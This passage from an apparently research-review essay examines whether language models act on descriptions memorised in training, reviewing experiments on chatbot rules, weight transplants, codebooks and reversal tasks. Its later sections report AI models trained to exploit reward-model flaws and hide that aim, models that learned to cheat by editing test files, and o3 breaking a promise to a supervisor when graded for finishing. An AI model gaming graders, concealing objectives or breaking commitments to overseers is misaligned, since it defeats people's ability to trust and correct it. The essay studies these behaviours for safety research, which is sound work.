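In the first three rows, the model recalled the original sentences perfectly. It could store a fact in either group of layers, but the location determined which further questions it could answer. This is strong evidence that storage matters, and it makes failures harder to diagnose with recall questions. A model may say that Pangolin speaks German and still fail to reply in German because it stored the description where the process that produces its replies can't use it.

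The distinction also seems to apply to facts from a model's main training. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which a model can use for further inferences in a given task, from "inert" facts, which it can recall but not build on. How easily a linear probe could read a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of later generalization than the model's recall of that fact.

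Storage and recall aren't always clearly separate inside a model. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two routes by which models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning. A model can add the fact while processing a person's name, or look it up at the end of the prompt, just before answering. Either route is sometimes enough on its own, but some cases require both.

### Learning facts before their consequences

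Feng and colleagues also asked how downstream components develop. Suppose a model already knows that John Doe lives in Tokyo when it reads that people in his city speak Japanese. It can reduce its loss by memorizing the new sentence, or by learning to retrieve "Tokyo" and turn it into "Japanese". If it doesn't yet know where he lives, only memorization is possible. This is the incentive argument for the link account, with the added condition that the model must know a description before demonstrations can teach the model to use it.

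The team tested this with invented relations. Each of 20 cities was paired with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The "dax" sentences correspond to descriptions and the "wug" sentences to demonstrations. The model trained on both kinds of sentence for 80 people. It then trained on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people, which used the same cities, and had to predict their animals.

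The model did much better on the new people if it had learned the first 80 people's facts before their animals, or both together, than if it had learned the animals first. The training text was the same in all three cases, and the model learned it each time. If the demonstrations only taught the model the format of "wug" sentences, the order shouldn't have mattered, because every version had the same amount of practice completing them. The version that saw the animals first had practiced these sentences less recently, but forgetting the format alone wouldn't explain why it couldn't pick the right animal from a list.

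*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) proves that training on questions about poorly stored facts can lead a model to ignore the name of the person in the question and give a generic plausible answer, even when it has stored the relevant fact. A model that is trained on Oryx's replies before learning Oryx's description might likewise learn to ignore descriptions.

This condition concerns auxiliary rules. The facts about the 20 new people came last in every version, so the experiment doesn't compare early and late held-out descriptions. The condition is compatible with the better order for programs, where models had also received the auxiliary code by the time they practiced.

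The experiment also tested only transfer to a new subject, as with Heron. The new people lived in the same 20 cities, so the model could succeed by learning that Tokyo goes with tigers. The experiment did not test whether the model could use a city whose animal it had never seen, which would be more like Pangolin's German.

### Transplanting the lesson

Feng and colleagues used a weight transplant to separate what the model learned from the animals from its knowledge of particular people:

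1. They trained a model on the "dax" facts and saved its weights.
2. They trained it further on the matching "wug" sentences and calculated how its weights changed.
3. They trained another copy of the original model on different "dax" facts, with the same people assigned to other cities.
4. They added the weight change from step 2 to this copy.

If step 2 had only taught the model which animal went with each person, the copy would give the old animals. If it had taught the model to turn cities into animals, the copy would give animals that matched its own facts. The average rank of those matching animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the team transplanted the change from a model that had trained on the "wug" sentences without first learning the facts, and the rank was 8.38. The old animals' average rank also improved, to 3.30, so the model had memorized some of them too.

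The transplant is the clearest evidence that demonstrations change recall, because the copy had finished storing its facts before it received anything learned from the animals. The transplant could therefore only change how the copy used those facts, much as training in selective retrieval changes which stored definitions a model looks up. It probably worked because both copies started with the same weights and stored their facts in compatible ways.

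The effect is less reliable than it appears from the headline figures. With the main training settings, the average over five runs was 1.7, compared with 8.9 for the control. Even at their best settings, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B averaged only 3.7, 4.6 and 5.2, and they gave the old animals more readily than the matching ones. With some settings, learning facts first or animals first also made little difference. Feng and colleagues suspect that an unknown mechanism also contributes.

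### From facts back to rules

The evidence about storage gives the link account only indirect support. Varied biographies and the location of a fact affect whether a model can use the fact, but neither effect requires the model to learn that descriptions predict behavior. Better descriptions could produce the same benefit. The results on rote learning and transplants give the account more support, because practice with some facts taught the model to use others it had already stored. But in both cases, the practice and test questions were about the same relation, so the results show how a link could form, but not that practice with French would create one for German.

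Late demonstrations had large effects in the trading-crew experiments, where the documents were varied, but mostly failed under supervised training for programs, where each program's code had only one form. Differences in how well the models stored the rules may also help explain this. Perhaps late demonstrations work when a model has stored a rule well enough, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

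A transplant could test the link account on rules. One model would learn the descriptions of Oryx and Pangolin, then train on Oryx's French replies without any thinking line. A copy of the original model would learn descriptions in which Pangolin speaks Spanish. The experimenter would then add the weight change from the French replies to this copy:

new weights = copy's weights + (weights after descriptions and replies − weights after descriptions)

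For comparison, another copy with the same Spanish description would receive the weight change from training on Oryx's replies without any descriptions. That training could teach the chatbot format and a tendency to speak French, but not how to match replies to descriptions. If only the first weight change made Pangolin speak Spanish, the demonstrations would have taught the model to use a description it had already stored. If both worked equally well, learning the format would be enough to make the model use the description. The experiment would need far more than one auxiliary chatbot, since a change learned from Oryx alone might just make every chatbot speak French.

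## Whether the model uses the description's meaning or a learned association

If a weight transplant from Oryx's replies made Pangolin speak Spanish, the model would clearly be using a stored description, but not necessarily its meaning. It may have learned from Oryx's replies only that a chatbot whose name appears near the name of a language tends to produce text in that language.

A learned association would fall between the link and format accounts. Under the format account, demonstrations teach nothing about how replies depend on descriptions. If the model learns an association, demonstrations do teach it that one kind of statement goes with one kind of output, but it responds to the words in a description rather than their meaning.

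A learned association can be narrow or broad. If the model only links the word "French" in a description with French replies, that would help with Heron but not with Pangolin. If it links whatever language the description names with the language of the reply, that would help with both. For a rule as simple as Pangolin's, a model using the broad association would give the same answer as one that understood the description.

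A model that uses a description's meaning can behave differently from one that uses a learned association when the description mentions more than one language. "Pangolin reads German and writes Danish" has the same words as "Pangolin reads Danish and writes German", so a model that relies on the words alone should treat the two descriptions alike. The seven rules that Berglund and colleagues tested include nothing like this. Meinke and Evans made word matching harder in several ways, which weakened the effect of their descriptions but didn't remove it.

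Fine-tuning can teach a model little more than word associations. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaMA and Gemma models fine-tuned on narrative text could answer simple questions about the facts in it, but did badly when a question reversed a fact, combined two facts or used one indirectly. These are older models, and the study concerns facts rather than rules.

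### Connections that make no sense

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared sensible connections with arbitrary ones. They adapted the John Doe experiments by Feng and colleagues, which had already paired cities with animals.

The dataset described 100 invented people in five groups of 20, and everyone in a group shared a fact and a consequence. For example, each person in one group was born in Brazil and "codes in Assembly", a programming language. The training text gave the fact for all 20 people in each group but the consequence for only four. The model then had to give the consequence for the other 16.

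The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten options (the five facts and the five consequences), counting from zero. A random order would give 4.5. A model that had learned only that "codes in" comes before a programming language, and guessed which one, would average 2. These are the results for five kinds of pairing:

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, disliked color | Sport, music |
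|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Every model did well on the real languages, but the models had already learned that people in Paris speak French, so the demonstrations may have taught them little beyond the format. The arbitrary pairings are more informative. In 17 of those 20 cases the average rank was below 2, so the models had usually learned more from the four examples per group than what kind of answer to give.

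Some of the 17 are too close to 2 to mean much. For each model and pairing, Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best test score, which somewhat inflates all the results. Mistral's 2.10 on the wrong languages is also not far from 2.5, the average for a model that kept putting the real language first and guessed among the rest.

The effect also appeared with real people's names. This version used 500 people and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports, and the training data included consequences for half the people. The five models had average ranks between 0.68 and 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the sports. The published standard error for Llama, 4.26, is presumably a misprint, because it is impossible for three runs with an average rank of 2.29.

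Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary cases hallucination, which seems a little harsh. In the training text, all four people with a given birthplace and a known programming language use the same language. Someone who knew nothing else, and started with no preference among the five languages, should give that language a probability of 5/9 for the next person from there. The inference is bad only for a reader who knows that birthplace doesn't determine programming language. Modern language models presumably have this information, but they made the connection anyway.

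The experiment therefore shows that a model can connect two statements even when one has no sensible reason to follow from the other. But each consequence in the test had already appeared in training for four other people, so the model was generalizing to a new subject, as with Heron's French, and not to a held-out rule.

### Filling in the missing entry

Why would four examples be enough? Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, and a table with four entries captures its main idea. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris. The training text says that Alice speaks French, but it doesn't give Raul's language. A very simple model could store how strongly each name favors each answer:

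| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training text determines three of the entries but not x. Training tends to fit the data with small weights, so x depends on how we measure size. One measure is the sum of the squared entries, 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0. In that case, the model does not learn that Raul speaks French.

Another measure is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. These values, σ₁ and σ₂, describe how much the matrix stretches space in its two main directions. Their squares add up to 3 + x², and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, |x − 1|. So

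(σ₁ + σ₂)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

When x is below 1, the right-hand side equals 4 + (1 − x)². When x is above 1, it equals (1 + x)². Both are smallest at x = 1, where the nuclear norm is 2, compared with about 2.24 at x = 0. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore gives x = 1, which completes the pattern and means that Raul speaks French.

The measure that applies depends on how the model stores the table. In a transformer, a word affects the answer through two matrices, the value matrix V and the output matrix O. Theorists often merge them into one matrix, W = OVᵀ, because the merged version can represent the same models. Huang and colleagues prove that the two versions learn different things. Once a model gets every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights, and the weights settle into the proportions that separate right from wrong answers by a given margin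 with the smallest weights. With one merged matrix, "smallest" refers to the sum of its squared entries, while with separate matrices it refers to the total for O and V, which gives W the smallest nuclear norm.

The reason is clearer if each person and each answer has a single hidden number, and each entry in the table is the product of the person's number and the answer's number. Setting all four numbers to 1 fits the known entries and also makes x equal 1. Making x equal 0 would take a second hidden number for each item and larger weights overall. Training on Alice's language changes the number for French, and training on Raul's city changes the number for Raul, so x changes even though it never appears in the training text. In the merged matrix, x is a separate entry, so training doesn't change it.

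Huang and colleagues confirmed the difference in a one-layer transformer, using 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and consequences. The training data included the consequence for only one person in each group of four. Both versions of the transformer learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices gave the right consequences for the other people.

They also calculated how strongly the pattern carries over when attention is fixed. If the right answer to every training question leads the wrong ones by at least 1, its lead on the test questions is at least

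√(people with known consequences / people without them)

or 1, whichever is smaller. With four people who have a known consequence and 16 who don't, this gives 0.5. The merged version gives a lead of 0 over the other possible consequences. With 20 consequences it can do no better than 5% on each, exactly like a model that has learned the format and nothing else.

This is an elegant explanation of transfer to new subjects, but it doesn't extend to held-out rules. Consider a table for the chatbots:

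| | Oryx | Pangolin |
|---|---|---|
| Description names French | 1 | 0 |
| Replies in French | 1 | 0 |
| Description names German | 0 | 1 |
| Replies in German | 0 | x |

The two columns have no overlap, so the singular values are √2 and √(1 + x²), and their sum is smallest at x = 0. Pattern completion needs at least one chatbot that pairs a German description with German replies. The formula for the lead is consistent with this, since it gives 0 when no member of a group has a known consequence.

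A pretrained model isn't restricted to this table and may already represent French and German as two examples of "the language in the description". If it does, what it learns from Oryx's row could apply to Pangolin's. That transfer would depend on earlier training, and the preference for a small nuclear norm can't explain it. The proofs also cover only a one-layer model with a separate symbol for every name and answer, so they are suggestive at best about models with billions of parameters.

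### Codes that a model can recite but not use

With the arbitrary pairings, models connect more than they should. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) report the opposite failure, in which a model has learned a definition and can use other definitions, but can't use this one. The title comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water they had passed. The rats had learned something that wasn't useful to them at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly don't learn this way.

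Their clearest test uses codebooks. A small one might turn "sun" into 4, "moon" into 9 and "star" into 2. The training text includes this full definition and exercises such as encoding "sun moon sun" as "4 9 4", but no exercise for this codebook contains "star". To pass the test, the model must encode "star star" as "2 2".

The real version had 4,096 codebooks, each of which turned the same 40 input symbols into some of 128 possible outputs. For each codebook, the model trained on one document with only the definition, 64 exercises without the definition, and 64 with the definition in front. In some codebooks, the researchers kept certain symbols out of all the exercises. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch and got these results:

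| Test | Definition in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recite the definition, including unpracticed symbols | No | Good |
| Encode new strings of practiced symbols | No | Good |
| Encode strings of unpracticed symbols | Yes | Good |
| Encode strings of unpracticed symbols | No | Close to zero |

The last row looks like a counterexample to the link account. The data contained over 260,000 exercises with a definition directly before them, so the model could have learned that definitions predict encodings. It did learn this for definitions in the prompt, but not for definitions in its memory.

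The researchers then tried *oracle retrieval*, in which they picked out a relevant training document themselves and put it in the prompt with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The model could now encode the unpracticed symbols very well. On a related task, irrelevant documents alone didn't help, so the benefit came from the information in the relevant document and not just from a more varied prompt.

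However, when the researchers removed the documents that combined a definition with an exercise, the model with retrieval got only about 6% of the unpracticed strings right. A model apparently has to learn how to apply a definition even when it is in the prompt, and putting demonstrations beside descriptions is a good way to teach this.

### Knowing a fact in one direction

A second task by Lampinen and colleagues gives a similar result with simpler material. They invented 20,000 facts like "dax are fiercer than fep". For 19,800 of them, the training text also gave the reverse, "fep are meeker than dax". The model couldn't reverse the remaining 200 without retrieval, even though it had seen how each relation reverses and could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

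If the model stored the meaning of "dax are fiercer than fep", the reverse should follow easily. In a later study, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found a way to get the reversals right and then looked at what had changed inside the model. Using the same task and three others, they hid parts of the training sentences and had the model fill them in, so it sometimes had to produce "dax" from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on the 200 missing reversals rose from near zero to between 99.5% and 100%, depending on the type of model. On statements about fictional celebrities, the same approach gave 45% for Gemma 3 4B and 86% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

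When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first name in a fact, accuracy fell to 0% on all three tasks where they could test this. The models needed practice at predicting the first name, and all their other practice with reversals couldn't replace it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries. The models' internal activity for a fact was far from that for its reverse, and linear probes showed no consistent step from one to the other. In the version closest to ordinary language models, the step from a fact to its reverse looked like the step to an unrelated fact.

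I would not rely too heavily on the distances, because the researchers measured activity just before the model gave its answer, and the two directions have different answers. The probes also can't rule out a more complicated connection. But the result is a good reason not to infer from correct behavior that a model has a single, general representation of a sentence's meaning.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic. Its method uses logical axioms to train only the vectors for newly added words, leaving the rest of the language model unchanged. The models then mostly did better than chance on tests of symmetry (if A is related to B, then B is related to A) and two similar properties, though not consistently on every question. The paper interprets the orderly structure of the new vectors as a sign of real relational understanding. That may be right, but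 well-organized associations could also produce both the orderly vectors and the above-chance performance.

### What the successful experiments had

The model that failed on the codebooks had no earlier training, and the codebooks are arbitrary, since only the definition connects "star" with 2. GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of German before it was trained on descriptions of Pangolin. This must explain part of the difference in results, but it can't explain all of it. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography model also started from scratch and learned arbitrary facts, yet it did well when questions were mixed into its training data.

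Their experiment left out whole people, however, while the codebook experiment left out single entries from codebooks that the model practiced using. In this respect, the unpracticed symbols are more like the undemonstrated clauses of the trading-crew Charter or the undemonstrated rules of Python 4 than like Pangolin. The exercises may even have made the model worse at the unpracticed symbols, because each exercise makes the outputs it contains more likely for that codebook and other outputs less likely, and the right outputs for unpracticed symbols would rarely or never appear. Leaving out all the exercises for some codebooks would avoid this problem.

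The model also had little need to recall a definition, because 64 exercises per codebook were probably enough for it to learn each practiced symbol directly, as with the number aliases.

The codebook model also differed in having to answer immediately. It could recite the definition, and it could encode the symbols when the definition was in its context, so it would presumably have succeeded if it had written the definition out first. The thinking line in the chatbot demonstrations and the written steps in the programming experiments both gave models a way to do this. Oracle retrieval similarly puts the description in the model's context, which suggests that the hard part is using a description stored only in the model's weights.

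Associations can also make up for a missing ability. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with facts about invented categories, arranged like a family tree of animals. If most birds in the training text have wings, a model can guess that an eagle has wings because "eagle" and "bird" appear in similar places. When such cues were strong, a model without retrieval did fairly well on reversed facts. Its accuracy dropped when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the tree as the right one and so had similar associations.

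Lampinen and colleagues suggest that something similar explains Pangolin's success in the two-document test, where the prompt named only the company that made it. In their account, the model can associate the company with Pangolin and Pangolin with German without treating either sentence as a rule. This may be why German did best in that test, since a word can easily bring a language to mind, but it doesn't explain the score of zero on the easier test.

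Association could also explain success on chatbot rules that look harder. A model trained on enough web pages can link "calling code" and "Australia" to 61, whether or not it has learned that Aardvark is supposed to give calling codes. Association is a much less plausible explanation for success on the functions that Cook and colleagues did not demonstrate, because applying the same operations in a different order can give a different answer.

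## Whether the effect holds for an assistant taught many described habits

A chatbot with one rule is much simpler than an assistant that has to handle every kind of conversation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a mixture of documents and demonstrations to teach a Claude Haiku model dozens of odd habits. They did this to create a model with a secret aim for other researchers to investigate, but their training was also a much larger version of the Pangolin experiment. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model that could already hold conversations.

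### Fifty-two invented preferences

When developers train an assistant on human preferences, they usually have a *reward model* score its answers in place of a person. The documents for both assistants describe 52 invented flaws in reward models. According to the documents, an answer gets a higher score if it is:

- a recipe that includes chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish;
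- Python code with variable names like "userName", although Python programmers normally prefer "user_name";
- a reply to a health question that doesn't advise the user to see a doctor.

The Llama experiment demonstrated 46 of these preferences and held out five. The remaining one is presumably the preference that Sheshadri and colleagues taught separately in a final stage, against answers in which the assistant admits that flaws in its training affected it.

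These descriptions state what something other than the assistant prefers ("Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate"), whereas Pangolin's state what Pangolin itself does ("Pangolin answers in German"). Learning that reward models prefer chocolate gives the assistant no reason to add it unless the assistant is trying to get a high score, so an assistant that cared only about its users would not add chocolate to a hummus recipe.

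### Demonstrations the model wrote itself

Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama on the documents as plain text, not as conversations. They then had this model write its own demonstrations:

1. They took users' requests from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and sampled six answers to each.
2. For four of the six, hidden instructions told the model to maximize the reward model's score, and the researchers began its answer with the start of a plan to exploit the flaws in the documents. The other two answers had no such help.
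3. They threw away the plans and kept only the final answers.
4. A language model judged each answer, which earned one point for every described preference that was both relevant and followed.
5. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained the model to prefer the former, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

They also removed every example in which the judge found any of the five held-out preferences to be relevant or followed.

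The researchers threw away the plans, so the demonstrations contain nothing equivalent to "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French". The model saw a strange answer next to a more normal one, with no explanation of the difference. This removes one of the main difficulties in interpreting the original chatbot result.

Marks and colleagues used the same documents and also held out five preferences, but their second stage was supervised fine-tuning on answers a model had written under special instructions, followed by reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO instead because it is simpler to run. The replication isn't fully independent, since Marks and one of his coauthors worked on both studies. It also doesn't restate the original's scores on the held-out preferences, so this section compares the two training methods but not the sizes of their effects.

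### The five held-out preferences

To test the model, the team generated 100 questions for each of the five held-out preferences and for five of the demonstrated ones. The questions made it obvious that the preference applied and that following it would be inappropriate. For chocolate, they included requests for sushi rice and French onion soup. Compared with the model trained only on the documents, the later models changed as follows:

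| Training after the documents | Demonstrated preferences | Held-out preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of answers | Followed much more often | Followed much more often |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers | Followed more often | Followed less often |

The final stage, which taught the DPO model to conceal its aim, did not remove these habits. So demonstrations of some habits can strengthen others that a full assistant has only read about, but whether they do depends on the training method. The two methods ranked the same way in Cook and colleagues' experiments on programs.

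The fall under supervised fine-tuning also implies that the documents-only model had followed the held-out preferences at least occasionally. The documents may not explain all of this, because about a dozen of the 52 preferences are for leaving something out, and an ordinary answer can do that by chance.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their filter caused the fall. Suppose they had held out a preference for movie recommendations. The filter removes every answer that the judge flags as recommending a movie. It should also remove answers where a recommendation would have fitted but didn't appear, but these are harder to spot, so some probably get through. The remaining examples then teach the model not to recommend movies.

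DPO mostly avoids this problem. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same request, it minimizes

−ln σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = ln P_new(y) − ln P_old(y)

Here P_old is the probability the model gave the answer before this stage, P_new is its probability now, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the better answer gives the length of a trip as "3.0 days", following a demonstrated preference for needless decimals, and the worse one gives it as "3 days". Both end without recommending a movie. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so each r has one term for the number and one for the ending. The ending's term is about the same in both, and it cancels:

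r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ≈ r("3.0 days") − r("3 days")

Supervised fine-tuning subtracts nothing, so it raises the probability of everything in the better answer, including the ending with no movie. This explanation is convincing and may also apply to the Python 4 results, but Sheshadri and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. A supervised run with a more accurate filter would test it.

The result calls for some caution because the test covered only five preferences. Asking 100 questions about each makes its score more precise but doesn't show how other preferences would have scored. The team also used the same kind of automatic judge to score the training answers and the test answers. If the judge scored some habits too highly, training would have favored answers that got those inflated scores, and the test would have counted such answers as successes.

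### A link, an aim or a resemblance

At least three explanations could account for DPO strengthening the held-out habits. The model may have learned, rule by rule, to do what its documents describe, as in the link account. It may have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and used the documents to learn how. Or the held-out habits may simply resemble the demonstrated ones.

Resemblance is a plausible explanation for some of the 52 preferences. One is against advice to see a doctor and another is against advice about stretching, so an assistant that has learned to omit the first kind of advice might omit the second without having read about it. Resemblance is a much less plausible explanation for others, such as putting a country's population in parentheses after its name, because a general tendency to make odd additions would rarely produce that specific one.

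A link and an aim are harder to tell apart, because the model uses the description in both cases. With a rule-by-rule link, the phrase "recipes with chocolate" leads the model directly to add chocolate, regardless of whose preference the document reports. With an aim, the model should act on what reward models prefer and disregard equally familiar facts about what mathematicians prefer. It should also follow preferences it encounters later, and drop a habit if it learns that the habit no longer earns a high score.

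Practice with a task format would do none of this, because it doesn't favor one party's preferences over another's.

The way Sheshadri and colleagues made their demonstrations makes the model more likely to learn a general aim. Most of the high-scoring answers probably came from a model instructed to maximize its score, since the team reports that answers produced without those instructions exploited the flaws less successfully. DPO therefore trained the model to behave without the instructions roughly as it had behaved with them. The simplest way to do that may be to act as if the instructions were always there. A model that had read about all 52 preferences would then follow the held-out ones too. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly describe the lesson as a general objective of exploiting whichever preferences apply.

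A more direct test gave weaker results. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. They checked whether the model followed the preference more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training for Haiku, but only slightly for Llama, whose confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama may have a weaker aim, or one that depends on the specific flaws in its documents. Because the prompt states the new preference, the test measures only the aim, not whether the model uses descriptions it remembers.

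A little evidence also comes from the model's internal activity, which a *sparse autoencoder* breaks into many separate features. Sheshadri and colleagues found that one of the 20 features most active on the DPO data was active when Llama wrote needless decimals, recommended movies, encouraged people to vote and gave countries' populations. It was also active on the documents describing these preferences. This suggests a shared mechanism rather than 46 unrelated habits, but a general link would explain it about as well as an aim would. The same feature responds to chemistry and technology in the original Llama, and the team doesn't report whether suppressing it would stop the habits.

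### Setting one authority against another

The best evidence for a general aim comes from a later study with a different purpose. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning makes models prioritize the approval of their *grader* (the automated process that scores their answers) over what users or developers want.

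They trained two copies of a model on different sets of documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The measure is the log-odds of a comprehension in the first copy minus the log-odds in the second. It is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users' preference. A model that just wrote more comprehensions after reading about them would score zero, because both copies read about them equally often. The effects of better programming or a more familiar format would also cancel out.

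The documents describe only what each authority prefers. Højmark and colleagues checked that the documents didn't show AI models acting on those preferences, because a model trained on such examples could have imitated the behavior without caring about anyone's approval. Sheshadri and colleagues report no such check for the documents about reward models.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. Each version learned from tasks whose prompts contained files with conflicting preferences, and the researchers kept only the attempts that followed the chosen authority. They also rewrote the model's reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared as its own goal.

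The researchers then trained each version on the documents about programming style, with no demonstrations afterward. On short Python problems, all three followed the authority they had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than when users wanted them and the grader didn't. On three other kinds of task, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to gpt-oss-120b's existing tendency to side with the grader.

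So a model that has learned an aim can act on preferences that its training data only described, and the aim largely determines which of them it acts on. But the rewritten reasoning contained an explicit statement of the aim, much as the thinking line contained Oryx's rule.

Two other models don't have that problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and a model called Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents about programming style. Averaged over three opponents (users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law), the difference in the rate of comprehensions in the grader's favor was as follows:

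| Model | Before training that rewarded cheating | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A link learned from matching descriptions and behavior can't easily explain this result, because the models had learned to cheat without documents about what graders prefer, and editing a test file demonstrates nothing about comprehensions. The result is also evidence against a narrower association between sentences about graders and whatever behavior those sentences mention. A general aim of satisfying the grader explains it easily, though the small effect on Kimi suggests that not every model that learns to cheat acquires this aim to the same degree.

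The researchers found a similar change in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then complete a task that required it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The documents' effect changed much less over the same run for conflicts between users, leadership and EU law in the programming-style tests, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

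These models reason in writing before they act, and in some of the published reasoning they explicitly recall the documents, so much of the effect may come from reciting a description and then following it. In early experiments, models could answer direct questions about the documents but often failed to use them in programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the training considerably to get reliable results. If another model showed no effect, it would therefore be hard to tell whether it lacked the aim or hadn't recalled the documents.

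### When the reader assumes that everyone agrees

Højmark and colleagues had first tried documents about only one authority at a time, which gave misleading results. All three versions of gpt-oss-120b responded about equally, whichever authority the documents described. The leadership-pleasing version's reasoning showed the cause, which the researchers call *belief transfer*. After training on documents in which EU law favored comprehensions, this version reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must endorse the law.

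The Llama documents describe only the preferences of reward models, so a model trained on them could make the same mistake. It could infer that users also like what reward models like, and add chocolate to please them. This isn't very likely for a preference that the documents describe as inappropriate, but it is more plausible for one about programming style.

### Documents that describe the aim itself

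The aim could also come from the documents rather than the demonstrations. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (early 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained base models on documents in which Claude always pursues reward and engages in *reward hacking*, getting a high score in ways that go against the intent of a request. The documents discuss this behavior without demonstrating it. A second set describes a Claude that never does it.

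The researchers supplied the format separately by putting harmless worked examples in the test prompt. In the largest model from one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents, or fell to 3.5% after the second. For a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. Descriptions without demonstrations did have an effect, but over 90% of the answers still involved no reward hacking, and one of the other models didn't reward hack more after the documents that encouraged it.

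More realistic training afterward weakened the effects, and the most harmful ones almost disappeared. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained models to be helpful, after which none of them reasoned much about reward. They then rewarded the models for both honest solutions and reward hacking. All the models cheated more, but those trained on documents about a reward-seeking Claude mentioned reward in their reasoning far more often. The documents apparently affected which aim the models connected with the same behavior, which is consistent with the trading-crew experiments. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, reports that 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior didn't prevent Llama 3.3 70B from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

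In the Llama replication, DPO may have either taught the model to please reward models or strengthened an aim the documents had already suggested.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Sheshadri and colleagues compare models with and without demonstrations, but every version they describe had read about all 52 preferences. Three further runs would help to explain the held-out habits:

| Change to the Llama experiment | Rule-by-rule link | General aim | Resemblance |
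|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the documents about the five held-out preferences | Habits disappear | Habits disappear | Habits remain |
| Attribute those five preferences to mathematicians instead of reward models | Habits remain | Habits mostly disappear | Habits remain |
| Write the demonstrations from a plain list of the 46 habits, with no instruction to maximize a score | Habits remain | Habits weaken, unless the model infers the aim from the demonstrations | Habits remain |

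Removing the five sets of documents is the most important of these changes, because while they remain, resemblance could explain an unknown share of the result. The experimenter should replace them with documents about other preferences. Changing the attribution needs care because of belief transfer, so documents stating that mathematicians like chocolate in recipes and that reward models don't would be better than documents that mention only the mathematicians.

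Even clear evidence that the model has an aim would not show exactly what that aim is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an AI might pursue a high reward for the whole task, reinforcement of each individual action, or its own deployment, and that all three are simple goals that generalize well across training. A model with any of these goals could have a reason to put chocolate in the hummus.
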